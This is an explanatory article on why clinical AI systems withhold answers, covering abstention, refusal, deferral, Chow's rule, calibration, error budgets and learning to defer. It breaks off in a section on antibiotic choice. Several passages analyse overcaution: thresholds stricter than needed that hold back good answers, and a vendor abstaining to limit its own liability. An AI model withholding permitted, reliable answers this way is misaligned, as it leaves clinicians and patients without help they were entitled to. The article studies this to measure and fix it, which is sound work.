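# Deferral and selective prediction in clinical AI: reasons for withholding an answer

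## What does it mean for a clinical AI system to withhold an answer?

Clinical AI systems take medical data, such as an X-ray, a pathology slide or a written history, and return an answer, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a flag that moves a scan up the reading list. Many of them return no answer for some cases, which a clinician then handles without the system's help. A system may withhold an answer because the answer might be unreliable, because the clinician might read the case better, or because somebody decided that the software should not give that kind of answer at all. The clinician may not be able to tell which reason applies.

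The question comes up wherever software takes over part of a clinician's work. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) examines whether software could report normal chest X-rays without a human reader in the United Kingdom, where a shortage of radiologists delays reports at many centres. Such software needs a way to hand cases back to a human reader.

Take an imaginary program that reads frontal chest X-rays for a handful of findings, among them pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). In one day it leaves five cases to the radiologist:

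- The patient moved, and the image is blurred.
- A faint line near the top of the lung could be the edge of a small pneumothorax or a fold of skin.
- The patient has only one lung, and the training images included nobody like that.
- The finding in question is a rib fracture, which the program reads well and the hospital's radiologists read better.
- The patient is ten years old, and the product's terms restrict it to adults.

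Withholding means giving no answer to a question the system could answer. All five cases qualify, because the program could have produced a score in each. Giving no score for a wrist X-ray would not count, because the program cannot assess wrists.

### Abstention, deferral and refusal

Abstention means withholding an answer because the system's own estimate of reliability is too low. The blurred image, the faint line and the patient with one lung are all examples, though the estimate for the blurred image is crude because it comes from an image-quality check that ignores the finding itself. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024), which compares abstaining software with people who suspend judgement, separates ambiguity from unfamiliarity. The faint line is ambiguous because the evidence does not favour either reading strongly enough. The one-lunged patient is unfamiliar, which is itself a reason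 to hold back even when the score looks decisive. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, accept both as legitimate grounds for abstaining, and include among those grounds regions of the data where even the best possible classifier would often be wrong. More training data would probably help with the one-lunged patient, but it cannot help with a line that the image itself leaves undecided.

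Refusal means withholding an answer because of the type of request, regardless of the answer's likely quality. The ten-year-old is an example, and real products have such rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s 2024 clearance summary for SmartChest describes a program that flags suspected pneumothorax and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) in patients aged 18 and over. According to the summary, SmartChest returns the label "NOT PROCESSED" if a study contains chest images outside the intended use, such as side views or images of patients of excluded ages. The same label therefore covers a side view, which an algorithm built for frontal images may well be unable to read, and a seventeen-year-old's frontal X-ray, which it could presumably read.

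Deferral means withholding an answer and handing the case to a named decision-maker, here a clinician. The term describes what happens next, not why, so it overlaps with the other two. All five cases are deferrals because the radiologist receives every one. The rib fracture is only a deferral, since the program's estimate of its own reliability was fine and no rule excluded the request. A system can choose when to defer in such cases through learning to defer, a method that trains the choice between model and clinician on how often each is right.

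Published papers use these terms more loosely. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of language models, defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query, including refusals over potential harm. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) computes its deferral rate as the share of cases that its checking layer does not accept automatically. One paper's "abstention rate" and another's "deferral rate" may therefore measure the same thing or quite different things.

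### Coverage, selective risk, calibration and the acceptance standard

In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases that pass a confidence test. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), which traces the idea to work by C. K. Chow in 1957, describes it as two functions. One makes the prediction, and the other returns 1 for "answer" or 0 for "withhold". Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those cases.

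Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) give a worked example in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*. A classifier faces 100 cases. It answers all 50 easy ones and is always right. On the 50 hard ones it is right 80% of the time, but it answers only 10 and withholds an answer on the other 40. It has answered 60 of the 100 cases, so its coverage is 60%. Two of those 60 answers are wrong, so its selective risk is about 3.3%.

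Coverage means little unless we know which cases were counted. Moon, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Selective-Review Coverage for Head-and-Neck Auto-Contours*, studied software that outlines organs for radiotherapy, along with two modules that pass low-risk outlines to spare human reviewers. In 1,167 of 3,968 archived Mayo Clinic records, the software had drawn an empty outline where the reference showed an organ. Both modules passed all of these blanks, which made up about 76% of everything each module passed. It would therefore have been badly misleading to read that coverage as the share of usable outlines. Moon, Jiang and colleagues warn that their data do not show how common such failures are in ordinary use.

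A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026), a position paper on how benchmarks score language models, compares a model whose stated confidence is always 95% but which is right 70% of the time with one whose stated confidence is 50% and which is right half the time. Only the second model is well calibrated, although it is less accurate. If answers were withheld only when confidence was low, the first model would almost never withhold one, because its confidence is always high.

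The acceptance standard is the error rate, fixed in advance, that an answer must meet before a clinician sees it. Suppose a hospital sets it at 5%. The FDA's 2023 summary for qXR-PTX-PE, another chest X-ray triage program for adults, gives a similar criterion, an AUC above 0.95. (AUC is the chance that the program scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it.) On 613 scans, the program reached 0.989 for pneumothorax. It missed 11 of the 201 scans that had one and wrongly flagged 15 of the 412 that did not, an error rate of 4.2%. That would meet the hospital's 5% standard on this test set. But a third of the scans showed a pneumothorax, and the error rate could be different in a clinic where few do.

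### The forced answer as a test

The most important distinction is whether the system's answer would have met the acceptance standard if it had given one. To test this, a tester switches off the option to withhold and records the answer the system then returns, called the forced answer. Withholding reflects a capacity limit if the forced answer would miss the standard, and is policy-driven if the answer would meet the standard but a rule or setting blocks it.

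Choe and colleagues formalize this with a counterfactual score, the expected performance of a classifier had it not been allowed to abstain. In the worked example, 32 of the 40 withheld answers would have been right, so the classifier would have scored 90 out of 100 if it had been required to answer every case. The 20% error rate on the withheld cases is more useful than the total score for identifying why they were withheld. That rate fails a 5% standard, which means the classifier has reached a capacity limit. It would meet a 25% standard, so any remaining reason for withholding would be policy. Choe and colleagues also describe a rival classifier that withholds in the same pattern but is right on only 60% of the hard cases. Both classifiers have 60% coverage, so coverage alone doesn't show that the rival's error rate on withheld cases is twice as high.

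None of this depends on which component stopped the answer. That component, called the trigger, can be a confidence threshold, an input-quality check, an age rule, or a content filter in a language model. Classifying cases by both the trigger and the counterfactual gives four combinations.

| Trigger | Forced answers would miss the standard (capacity limit) | Forced answers would meet the standard (policy-driven withholding) |
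|---|---|---|
| Reliability check, such as a confidence threshold or an image-quality check | Blurred images that the program misreads one time in three | Faint lines that the program reads with 3% error, held back by a threshold stricter than the 5% standard |
| Rule about the type of request, such as an age limit or a content filter | Excluded patients on whom the program does badly | Excluded patients on whom the program does as well as the standard demands |

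People tend to expect low confidence to hold back poor answers and rules to hold back good ones (the top left and bottom right cells). Mistakes happen in the other two cells. An overcautious threshold holds back good answers but looks like real uncertainty, and an age limit can look like needless bureaucracy while it protects patients from a model that cannot read their images.

The age limit is also the case with the best data. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025) tested Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial tool with European clearance for people aged 14 and over, on chest X-rays from 958 children aged 2 to 14. In effect, the study forced answers that the age limit would normally rule out. At the vendor's recommended cut-off for adults, the tool classified 83.4% of the images correctly, with an accuracy of 78% at ages 2 to 6 and 89.7% at ages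 7 to 14.

If the acceptance standard allowed 15% error, withholding answers for the younger children, where the error rate is 22%, would reflect a capacity limit. The error rate for the older children is about 10%, which meets the standard, so withholding answers for them under the age rule would be policy-driven. The error rate for the two groups combined is 16.6%, which would make the whole rule look like a capacity limit. The test needs a group of similar cases because a single forced answer is either right or wrong, and the choice of group can determine the result.

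When Agarwal and colleagues raised the cut-off for a positive finding from 15 to 44.5 on the tool's 100-point scale, accuracy across all the children rose to 89.8%, enough for the pooled group to pass, but sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays that the tool caught, fell from 87.5% to 80.0%. They also chose the new cut-off using the same children they then scored, which inflates the accuracy figure. They had removed 42 of the original 1,000 images for poor quality, so the study includes no forced answers on those images.

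Age rules often reflect a real limit in the model. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of imaging models built for adults and applied unchanged to children. Eighteen reported worse performance in children. Sensitivity for lung nodules ranged from 68% to 100% in adults and from 26% to 68% in children, and performance was worst in children aged two and under across every kind of task. Some age rules come from outside the product. *Towards Accurate Point-of-Care Tests for Tuberculosis in Children* (2022) reports that the World Health Organization conditionally recommended computer-aided reading of chest X-rays for tuberculosis in people aged 15 and over. The review also notes that such software can outperform human readers in younger children. The rule alone therefore doesn't show whether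 a vendor who follows it is withholding good answers, bad ones or a mixture.

### When the clinician would do better

The rib fracture is hard to place in the table. Suppose the program errs on 4% of fractures and the radiologists on 2%. The program's forced answer meets the 5% standard but a routing setting blocks it, so strictly the case is policy-driven. Yet nobody wrote a rule against fractures. The setting exists because the radiologists make fewer errors than the program, a comparison that the acceptance standard leaves out. For such cases, Choe and colleagues suggest scoring each deferral by the clinician's result minus the result the model would have had. Here the gain is two percentage points.

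Handing over a hard case does not guarantee a better reading, and can lead to a worse one. In another of their examples, a hospital comparing radiology programs knows that on some images its own radiologists would also decline to commit, or would be biased.

A single number cannot always show whether the program or the doctor is better. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared a chest X-ray program with one emergency physician and found that their errors were complementary. Counting a finding when either reported it raised sensitivity to 90.0% but lowered specificity, the share of clear images correctly called clear, to 90.0% from the program's 97.0%. Requiring both to report it gave 99.5% specificity but only 45.0% sensitivity. These figures come from statistically combining the program's readings with one physician's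 separate readings, so they are weak evidence of how doctors would perform when using the program. They do suggest that the better reader varies from case to case and depends on how much worse a missed pneumothorax is than a false alarm.

### Epistemic abstention and prescriptive refusal

Ravikumar makes a closely related distinction for language models between epistemic abstention, when a model's calibrated confidence falls below a threshold, and prescriptive refusal, when a policy rules out the answer the model would otherwise have given. Ravikumar criticizes leading benchmarks for giving no credit for declining to answer, so that a guess always scores at least as well, and proposes scoring right, wrong and abstained as three separate outcomes.

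The confidence a system needs before answering depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and an abstention earns nothing, then answering with confidence p has an expected value of p − λ(1 − p), which is positive only when p exceeds λ/(λ + 1). The threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and 67% when λ is 2. Requiring 95% confidence treats a wrong answer as 19 times as bad as a right answer is good. Whoever sets an acceptance standard is therefore deciding how bad an error is, and a capacity limit always depends on that decision.

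Ravikumar scores only epistemic abstention, arguing that mixing in refusals would confound the measurement. Declining a dangerous request under a provider's safety policy doesn't show whether the model knew the answer, and safety benchmarks already score such refusals separately. Epistemic abstention and policy refusals also need different test material. Questions with no available answer, such as the current time in a named place when the model has no clock, can expose a capability gap, while testing a policy gap requires someone to specify the rule.

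This is sound for benchmarks, but it sorts cases by trigger, which is one side of the table. A confidence score below the threshold does not prove that the answer would have been poor, which Ravikumar acknowledges by asking for calibration checks alongside the scores. The model's wording is even weaker evidence. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) divides language-model refusals into those where the model cannot answer and those where it should not, but a refusal of one kind can easily be worded as the other. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that models often announce a refusal and then answer, or agree to answer and then fail to do so, so its annotators judged whether the model had carried out the request, regardless of what it said.

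### What each reason calls for

A capacity limit calls for a better model, a repeat X-ray or a clinician who can bring in other information, such as a CT scan or the patient's history. Policy-driven withholding calls for a person who can justify the rule or change it. Retraining will not produce an answer for a ten-year-old while the age rule stands. Mistaking a capacity limit for a policy is worse. If a hospital assumed the whole age limit was excess caution and lifted it, it would show its doctors wrong readings for more than one in five of the youngest children, based on Agarwal and colleagues' figures.

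Policy-driven abstention can be justified. A vendor with no test data on children can reasonably decline to answer for them until it has some, even if the answers would turn out to be good. Choe and colleagues note that a vendor can also abstain for a less comfortable reason, to limit its own liability for wrong predictions.

The same question arises when abstention rates differ between groups of patients. Ravikumar gives the example of a model that abstains more often on medical questions in Swahili. The higher rate is appropriate if the model lacks competence in Swahili, but something is wrong if it abstains more often in one language than in another on equally difficult questions. Pooled figures cannot distinguish these cases. Ravikumar proposes reporting the model's accuracy on the questions it attempts, for each group and at matched difficulty. This helps, but it does not measure the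 withheld answers, which are the ones in dispute.

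## How does a system decide that a case is too uncertain to answer?

A system that abstains usually uses the model and the data to compute a confidence score for each case, and withholds an answer if the score falls below a threshold. A person sets the threshold by deciding how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, so whether a case counts as "too uncertain" depends on that judgment as well as on the score.

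### Chow's rule

The standard rule for setting the threshold goes back to C. K. Chow. Chow (1957) treated machine character recognition as a problem of risk, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) credits the cost-based model used today to his 1970 paper.

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and withholding costs c, which covers the clinician's time and the delay. Let p be the probability of the most likely answer. That answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of giving it is 1 − p. Withholding costs c whatever the truth turns out to be. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as withholding when 1 − p ≤ c, or

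p ≥ 1 − c.

Take an X-ray to which the program from the previous section assigns a 0.93 probability of no pneumothorax. The expected cost of answering is 0.07. If withholding costs 0.10, the threshold is 0.90 and the program answers. If withholding costs 0.02, the threshold is 0.98 and the program withholds. The image, the model and the probability are the same both times. A hospital with a backlog of unread scans might reasonably choose the higher cost, and one with a radiologist free to look straight away might choose the lower. (In both cases c is a fixed price. Rules that also estimate how often the clinician would be right belong to learning to defer.)

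Ravikumar's scoring rule for language models is Chow's rule in different units, where a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer corresponds to c = 1/(1 + λ).

A confidence threshold can therefore produce policy-driven withholding. Suppose the acceptance standard allows 5% error but c is set at 0.02. The program then sends cases with probabilities between 0.95 and 0.98 to the radiologist as uncertain, although it would get fewer than 5% of them wrong if its probabilities are accurate. Cases at 0.93 would have 7% error and miss the standard, so withholding them reflects a capacity limit. The clinician would see the same label on both groups, even if the provider had not lowered any confidence scores on purpose.

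The simple form of the rule also treats a missed pneumothorax and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose instead that a miss carries a penalty of 10, a false alarm 1 and withholding 0.10. If the program assigns a 93% probability to a pneumothorax, reporting one has an expected penalty of 0.07, so the program answers. If it assigns a 93% probability to a clear lung, reporting that has an expected penalty of 0.70, so it withholds. It would need a probability of 99% to report the lung as clear. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty for withholding vary from case to case, which would let a hospital set a higher one at night, when nobody is on site to read the scan.

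Many hospitals would struggle to put a number on the harm from each kind of error or from withholding an answer. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) avoids the need for these numbers by limiting the share of cases in which the system may withhold an answer. But I think a hospital that lets its software pass on 30% of scans has still implicitly judged how harmful withholding is.

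Chow's rule also needs probabilities accurate enough to put each case on the correct side of the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if c is 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both lie above the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class.

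Those errors can be large. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained five neural networks to tell diseased from normal images of the digestive tract, then tested them on images with different resolutions. The networks were badly overconfident on the new images. The best single correction divided the log-odds behind each probability by about 3, which would turn a stated 0.93 into about 0.70. With c at 0.10, the system would answer that case before the correction and withhold it afterwards. The correction doesn't change the order of the cases, so it doesn't make the system better at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

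### What makes confidence low

A system's confidence can fall because the evidence is ambiguous (a faint line), the input is unfamiliar (a patient with one lung), or the input is poor or incomplete (a blurred image, or a record with no blood results). Different scores detect these different problems.

The simplest score is the highest class probability, the p in Chow's rule. Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. With two possible answers, entropy ranks cases in the same order as the highest probability, since an even split is the most uncertain case under both. With three or more, the rankings can differ. A 50/50/0 split and a 50/25/25 split have the same highest probability, but their entropies are 1 bit and 1.5 bits.

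Both scores are good at finding ambiguity. They can fail on unfamiliar input, because a network that must divide 100% between "pneumothorax" and "clear" may put 99% on one of them for a patient unlike anyone in its training data. Poor input can also lead to misplaced confidence. *Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* (2026) tested four medical vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. The models gave confident wrong answers when tested on corrupted images, corrupted text and images that did not match the text. The paper proposes a separate reliability layer that accounts for the condition of the input.

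A distance score measures unfamiliarity directly, by reducing each image to a list of numbers and calculating how far that list is from those of the training images. The one-lunged patient's image should be far from them. The image with the skin fold may be very close, because the training data probably contained many similar lines.

Disagreement between separately trained models is another sign that a case is unfamiliar. For example, one set of four models might each give a 50% chance of pneumothorax, while in another set two give 95% and two give 5%. Both sets average 50%, so the entropy of the average is the same, but only the models in the second set disagree. Their disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

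| Score | Detects best | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Ambiguous evidence | Unfamiliar or damaged images that the model scores decisively |
| Entropy | Ambiguous evidence, including a spread over several diagnoses | The same images |
| Disagreement between models | Unfamiliar input | Errors that all the models share |
| Distance from training data | Unfamiliar input, and some damaged images | Ambiguous images of a familiar kind |
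| Quality or completeness check | Poor or missing input | Clear, complete input that is ambiguous or unfamiliar |

None of these scores is enough by itself to identify the source of uncertainty. A blurred image can lower the highest probability just as a skin fold does, and it can also lie far from the training data. Combining scores into one number makes the source even harder to identify. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, sorted hospital stays into care pathways using a confidence score that combined the gap between the two leading pathways with the share of relevant information present in the record. A low score could mean that the two pathways were nearly tied or that the record lacked relevant information. Distinguishing these cases would require storing the two parts of the score separately.

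### When withholding more cases does not help

A risk-coverage curve shows how a system's error rate changes as it withholds more answers. To draw one, a tester removes the least confident cases first and plots the error rate on the remaining cases against coverage, the share of cases answered. In the endoscopy study, accuracy was 68.3% when the networks answered every case, 72.7% at 75% coverage, 77.5% at 50% and 85.2% at 25%.

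Raising the confidence threshold can lower accuracy. Suppose a system gives 60 answers with confidence above 0.9, of which 90% are right, and 40 with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, of which 95% are right. With the threshold at 0.8, 92 of its 100 answers are right. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removes the 40 answers from the more accurate group, and accuracy falls to 90%.

Doku calls such a band an inversion zone, and proves that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no inversion zones. This is because accuracy at the lower threshold is a weighted average of accuracy in the band and accuracy above it, so removing the band lowers accuracy exactly when the band is more accurate than the cases above it. A stricter condition, which Doku calls rank-accuracy alignment, requires that a case with higher confidence is never less likely to be right than one with lower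 confidence. This rules out inversion zones, and a tester can check both conditions on cases that were not in the training data.

Doku argues that the conditions fail when the confidence score does not match the source of the errors. Doku separates structural uncertainty, which comes from having too little data, from contextual uncertainty, which comes from circumstances the model does not observe, such as change over time. The main evidence comes from a model that learned from early film ratings and predicted later ones, with confidence based on how many ratings the user and the film already had. Withholding the least confident 10% of predictions cut the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than withholding nothing. Having many old ratings did not protect the predictions against changes in taste. Resetting the thresholds on more recent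 ratings did not help, because the score ranked the predictions wrongly. Using disagreement among five models as the score worked much better, cutting the error from 1.024 to 1.001 as more predictions were withheld, with one small reversal.

A hospital could run into the same problem if it changed when it orders a test. New patients' records would still resemble thousands of old ones, but the link between the record and the diagnosis would have changed. This is a guess by analogy. In a single-author preprint, Doku found no inversions in clinical data from 10,000 hospital stays in the MIMIC-IV database. Accuracy rose from 34.8% at full coverage to 93.0% at a threshold of 0.8. Only 3% of the stays passed that threshold, so a system's curve can satisfy every condition of the theorem even when the system answers almost no cases.

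### StratCP and error budgets

A hospital can also start by setting a limit on errors, for instance that on average no more than 5% of the diagnoses it acts on should be wrong. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes StratCP, a method that works this way. StratCP processes an existing model's output without retraining the model, but it needs calibration data from patients in the same setting whose cases experts have already labelled.

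For each possible call, such as that a brain tumour carries an IDH mutation (a genetic change used to classify these tumours), StratCP scores the new patients and compares their scores with those of the calibration patients. Each new patient gets a p-value, which is small if calibration patients for whom the call would have been wrong rarely scored as high. StratCP then selects the patients whose p-values are small enough to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong calls among those selected, within the chosen limit.

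A 5% error budget allows an average of five wrong calls per 100 selected patients, so any one batch may contain more. It doesn't limit how many patients with the mutation go unselected. Zitnik Lab, which developed StratCP, tested it against standard conformal prediction, the statistical technique it builds on. In those tests, 4.6% of StratCP's IDH-mutant calls were wrong, compared with 9.6% for the standard method. On a task with 39 eye conditions, both methods kept errors within 5%, but StratCP selected about 119 patients and the standard method about 98.

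For the remaining patients, StratCP returns a prediction set, a shortlist of diagnoses meant to contain the true one at a target rate such as 95%. Ordinary prediction sets meet this target across all patients but can miss it among deferred patients, who are harder to diagnose. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for all 60 easy patients and 35 of 40 deferred patients, the overall rate is 95%, but the rate among deferred patients is only 87.5%. StratCP avoids this by calibrating the shortlists only on past patients whom the same rule would have deferred. It can also use clinical guidelines to favour shortlists of related diagnoses, such as neighbouring stages of diabetic eye disease.

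So the clinician receives a partial answer, and the number of labels in the set hints at the source of the uncertainty. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (2026) counts a set containing both lung-cancer subtypes as an abstention. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (2022) notes that a set can also be empty. Two labels suggest that the case is ambiguous, while an empty set suggests that it resembles neither class. These are only hints, since a badly stained slide could produce either result.

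### What two systems deferred

StratCP's guarantees depend on the calibration patients resembling the new patients. Two 2026 studies examined deferral when the new images came from a different source or had different characteristics, which is closer to what happens when a hospital installs software built elsewhere.

Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues trained their networks on 837 images of the most common resolution and tested them on 5,909 images of other resolutions. This was much harder than a random split, with an AUC of 0.723 compared with 0.994. When the networks answered only the 25% of images with the lowest entropy, specificity rose from 84.5% to 98.5% and sensitivity from 46.1% to 61.1%. (Elsewhere the paper gives the starting figures as 87.4% and 41.7%, but the pattern is the same.) Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from fewer false alarms, and the networks still missed 39%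 of the diseased images they answered.

The paper's own figures are evidence against its conclusion that abstention reliably picks out normal cases. They imply that about 525 of the 1,477 answered images showed disease and that the networks called about 204 of these normal. On those numbers, about 18% of the "normal" answers were wrong, compared with about 4% of the "abnormal" ones. A hospital that accepts an error rate of up to 5% could use only the abnormal answers. A single entropy threshold applies the same cutoff to both kinds of answer, and separate thresholds for each class are meant to solve this problem.

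The deferred images were disproportionately of ulcerative colitis, an inflammation of the bowel whose milder grades look close to normal. Average entropy was 0.539 for the mildest grade, compared with 0.319 for polyps and 0.078 for severe inflammation of the oesophagus. Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues attributed this to ambiguity, because the disease can look subtle, but unfamiliarity is just as plausible an explanation. The full dataset held 812 images of the four main colitis grades and the test set held 800, which leaves about a dozen for training. By the same count, the training images included no polyps, yet the networks were fairly confident about polyps. If the counts are right, entropy was a poor guide to what the networks had been trained on.

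In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) trained three kinds of model to outline liver tumours on CT scans from 103 patients, then tested them on 118 scans from other hospitals. They scored each outline by Dice, which measures overlap with an expert's outline on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives their results for the convolutional model, which did best on these scans.

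| Coverage | Mean Dice, least confident deferred first | Tumour missed completely, same order | Mean Dice, only empty outputs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.366 | 28.8% | 0.366 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 20.8% | 0.408 |
| 80% | 0.459 | 11.7% | 0.450 |
| 70% | 0.516 | 7.2% | 0.450 |
| 50% | 0.627 | 0.0% | 0.450 |

The early gain comes from 22 scans on which the model outlined nothing. An empty outline scores zero, and Kutlu and colleagues assigned those scans zero confidence. Removing them raises the average score from 0.366 to 0.450 without any ranking of the other 96. Ranking by confidence starts to help only below about 80% coverage, where it helps a good deal.

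Even the early gain may not carry over to a clinic. Kutlu and colleagues kept only scans that contained a tumour, so an empty output was always a mistake. Many ordinary patients have no tumour, so an empty output would often be correct. A rule that deferred every empty output would send most scans of healthy livers to the radiologist.

The 35 scans deferred at 70% coverage had a median tumour volume of 1.9 mL and a mean Dice of 0.01. The scans that the model kept had a median tumour volume of 27 mL. The deferrals reflected capacity limits, but the reason for those limits is less clear. Tumours under 5 mL made up 1.9% of the training cases and 31.4% of the new ones, which suggests unfamiliarity. But small tumours are also inherently hard. Kutlu and colleagues cite benchmark results in which even the best models trained on the same collection found only about half of the lesions. More small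 tumours in the training data would probably help, though it is hard to say how much.

Deferral worked far less well for the transformer model, whose mean Dice was only 0.392 at 50% coverage. The model never returned an empty outline, and its peak probability averaged 0.977 on the 26 scans where it missed the tumour entirely.

Kutlu and colleagues also tested whether a threshold chosen at one site would work at another. They set each model's threshold to keep 70% of 15 scans, then applied it unchanged to the 118 scans. The convolutional model kept 78% of them and the transformer kept 41%. A hospital using the transformer with that threshold would have seen "uncertain" on 59% of its scans instead of the intended 30%.

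## How does a system learn to leave a case to the clinician?

A system that abstains needs to estimate only its own reliability, but one that learns to defer must also estimate how likely the clinician is to be right about the same case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising the non-pigmented kind. If the model deferred based only on its own confidence, it would pass these cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient may be better off with the model's uncertain answer.

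### Comparing the model with the clinician

Chow's rule sets a fixed penalty for withholding an answer. Madras and colleagues replaced that penalty with the decision-maker's error on each case, and proved that the two methods have the same training objective if the decision-maker is equally likely to err on every case. For example, if a radiologist is wrong 8% of the time on every kind of image, and the penalty for using the radiologist's time is 0.02, the total penalty is always 0.10. Real radiologists find some images much harder than others, so a system with a fixed penalty sends them some cases that they read badly and keeps others that they read well.

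Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the optimal rule. If p is again the probability of the model's most likely answer, and q is the probability that the clinician is right on the same case, the system makes the fewest errors by deferring when

q ≥ p.

If there is a penalty c for using the clinician's time, the condition becomes q − c ≥ p. The clinician may also know things the image doesn't show, such as the patient's history, so q can be higher than p even for the best possible model of the image.

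The table applies the rule, with no charge for time, to three findings on chest X-rays.

| Finding | Model right (p) | Radiologist right (q) | Result | Effect of deferring 100 such cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible pneumothorax hidden behind a rib | 0.60 | 0.50 | Answered | 10 more errors |
| Faint line near the top of the lung | 0.60 | 0.90 | Deferred | 30 fewer errors |
| Clear rib fracture | 0.97 | 0.98 | Deferred | 1 fewer error |

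The system sends both the faint line and the fracture to the radiologist with the same output, "deferred." If it had to answer, it would be wrong on 40% of faint lines, which fails a 5% acceptance standard. It defers those because it can't read them well enough. It would be wrong on 3% of fractures, which meets the standard, and it defers those only because the radiologist is slightly better.

The hidden pneumothorax is more worrying. The rule assigns each case to the better of two readers, even when neither is good enough, so the system answers this one although 40% of such answers would be wrong. To uphold its acceptance standard, a hospital needs a separate check, which could send the patient for a CT scan.

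### Training the model and the deferral rule together

To train such a system, a developer needs past cases that record the image, the true diagnosis and the clinician's opinion. Mozannar and Sontag add one output to an ordinary classifier, so that a program choosing between "pneumothorax" and "clear" gets a third option, "defer". The network divides 100% among the three. For each training case, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

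−log s(true diagnosis) − [clinician right] × log s(defer),

where s is the share that the network gives to an option, and the bracket is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 otherwise. The loss always falls when the network gives more to the true diagnosis. It falls when the network gives more to "defer" only if the clinician was right. After training, the system chooses the option with the largest share.

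Mozannar and Sontag proved that the ideal solution to this training problem follows the optimal rule. In that solution, "defer" gets a share of q/(1 + q), and each diagnosis gets its probability divided by 1 + q. For the faint line, the shares are 0.316 and 0.211 for the two diagnoses and 0.474 for "defer". For the fracture, they are 0.490, 0.015 and 0.495. The two cases would therefore look almost identical in a log that kept only the "defer" share. The diagnosis shares are also needed to show that the model was unsure about the faint line and confident about the fracture.

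A developer could instead train the diagnostic model alone, train a second model to predict when the clinician is right, and compare the two. This also leads to the optimal rule in principle, but it can waste a limited model's capacity. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups of patients, one of which the expert reads perfectly. A simple model trained on everyone may fit neither group. If the model is trained together with the deferral rule, the expert can handle the first group and the model's capacity can go to fitting the second.

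In 200 simulated trials of a similar problem, joint training beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only when Mozannar and Sontag removed the diagnostic part of the loss for every case that the expert got right. When they gave that part half or full weight, joint training only matched separate training.

This setting complicates the forced-answer test. With it, the model gets no training in diagnosing the cases that the clinician reads well, so its forced answers on those cases may be poor. They would then reflect a real capacity limit that the developer's choice of setting helped to create.

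The trained network also gives an estimate of q, the expert's probability of being right, but this estimate can exceed 1. The share for "defer" should equal q/(1 + q), which is at most one half, but nothing in the training enforces this limit. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, tested the method on a standard set of small photographs with a simulated expert. On 39.4% of the test images, the network's output implied a value of q greater than 1.

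Verma and Nalisnick's version makes a separate yes-or-no estimate for each option, including whether the expert is right. The average gap between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy fell from 7.6 percentage points, with estimated probabilities above 1 capped at 1, to 3.0. Their version also estimated an expert's errors better on about 10,000 skin-lesion images. However, that "expert" was another neural network with 74% accuracy, so the result is only weak evidence that the method can model real dermatologists.

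With a calibrated estimate, a system could show a clinician both p and q instead of just "deferred". But an error of three points is larger than the gap between 0.97 and 0.98, so it could easily change whether the system defers the fracture. Estimation error is much less likely to change the decision for the faint line, where the gap is 30 points.

### A reward for deferring

Developers can also weight the comparison in the clinician's favour. In *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020) trained a system to choose among four antibiotics for women with uncomplicated urinary tract infections. They used 15,806 specimens from two Boston hospitals. Laboratory tests had shown which of the four drugs would work on each infection, so they could score the clinician's choice and the system's choice for the same patient.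 They added "defer" as a fifth option, which earned the score of the clinician's choice plus a bonus, λ_defer.

Boominathan and colleagues intended the bonus to reduce alert fatigue, doctors' tendency to ignore computer warnings when there are too many. They wanted the algorithm to step in only where doctors were especially likely to choose badly.

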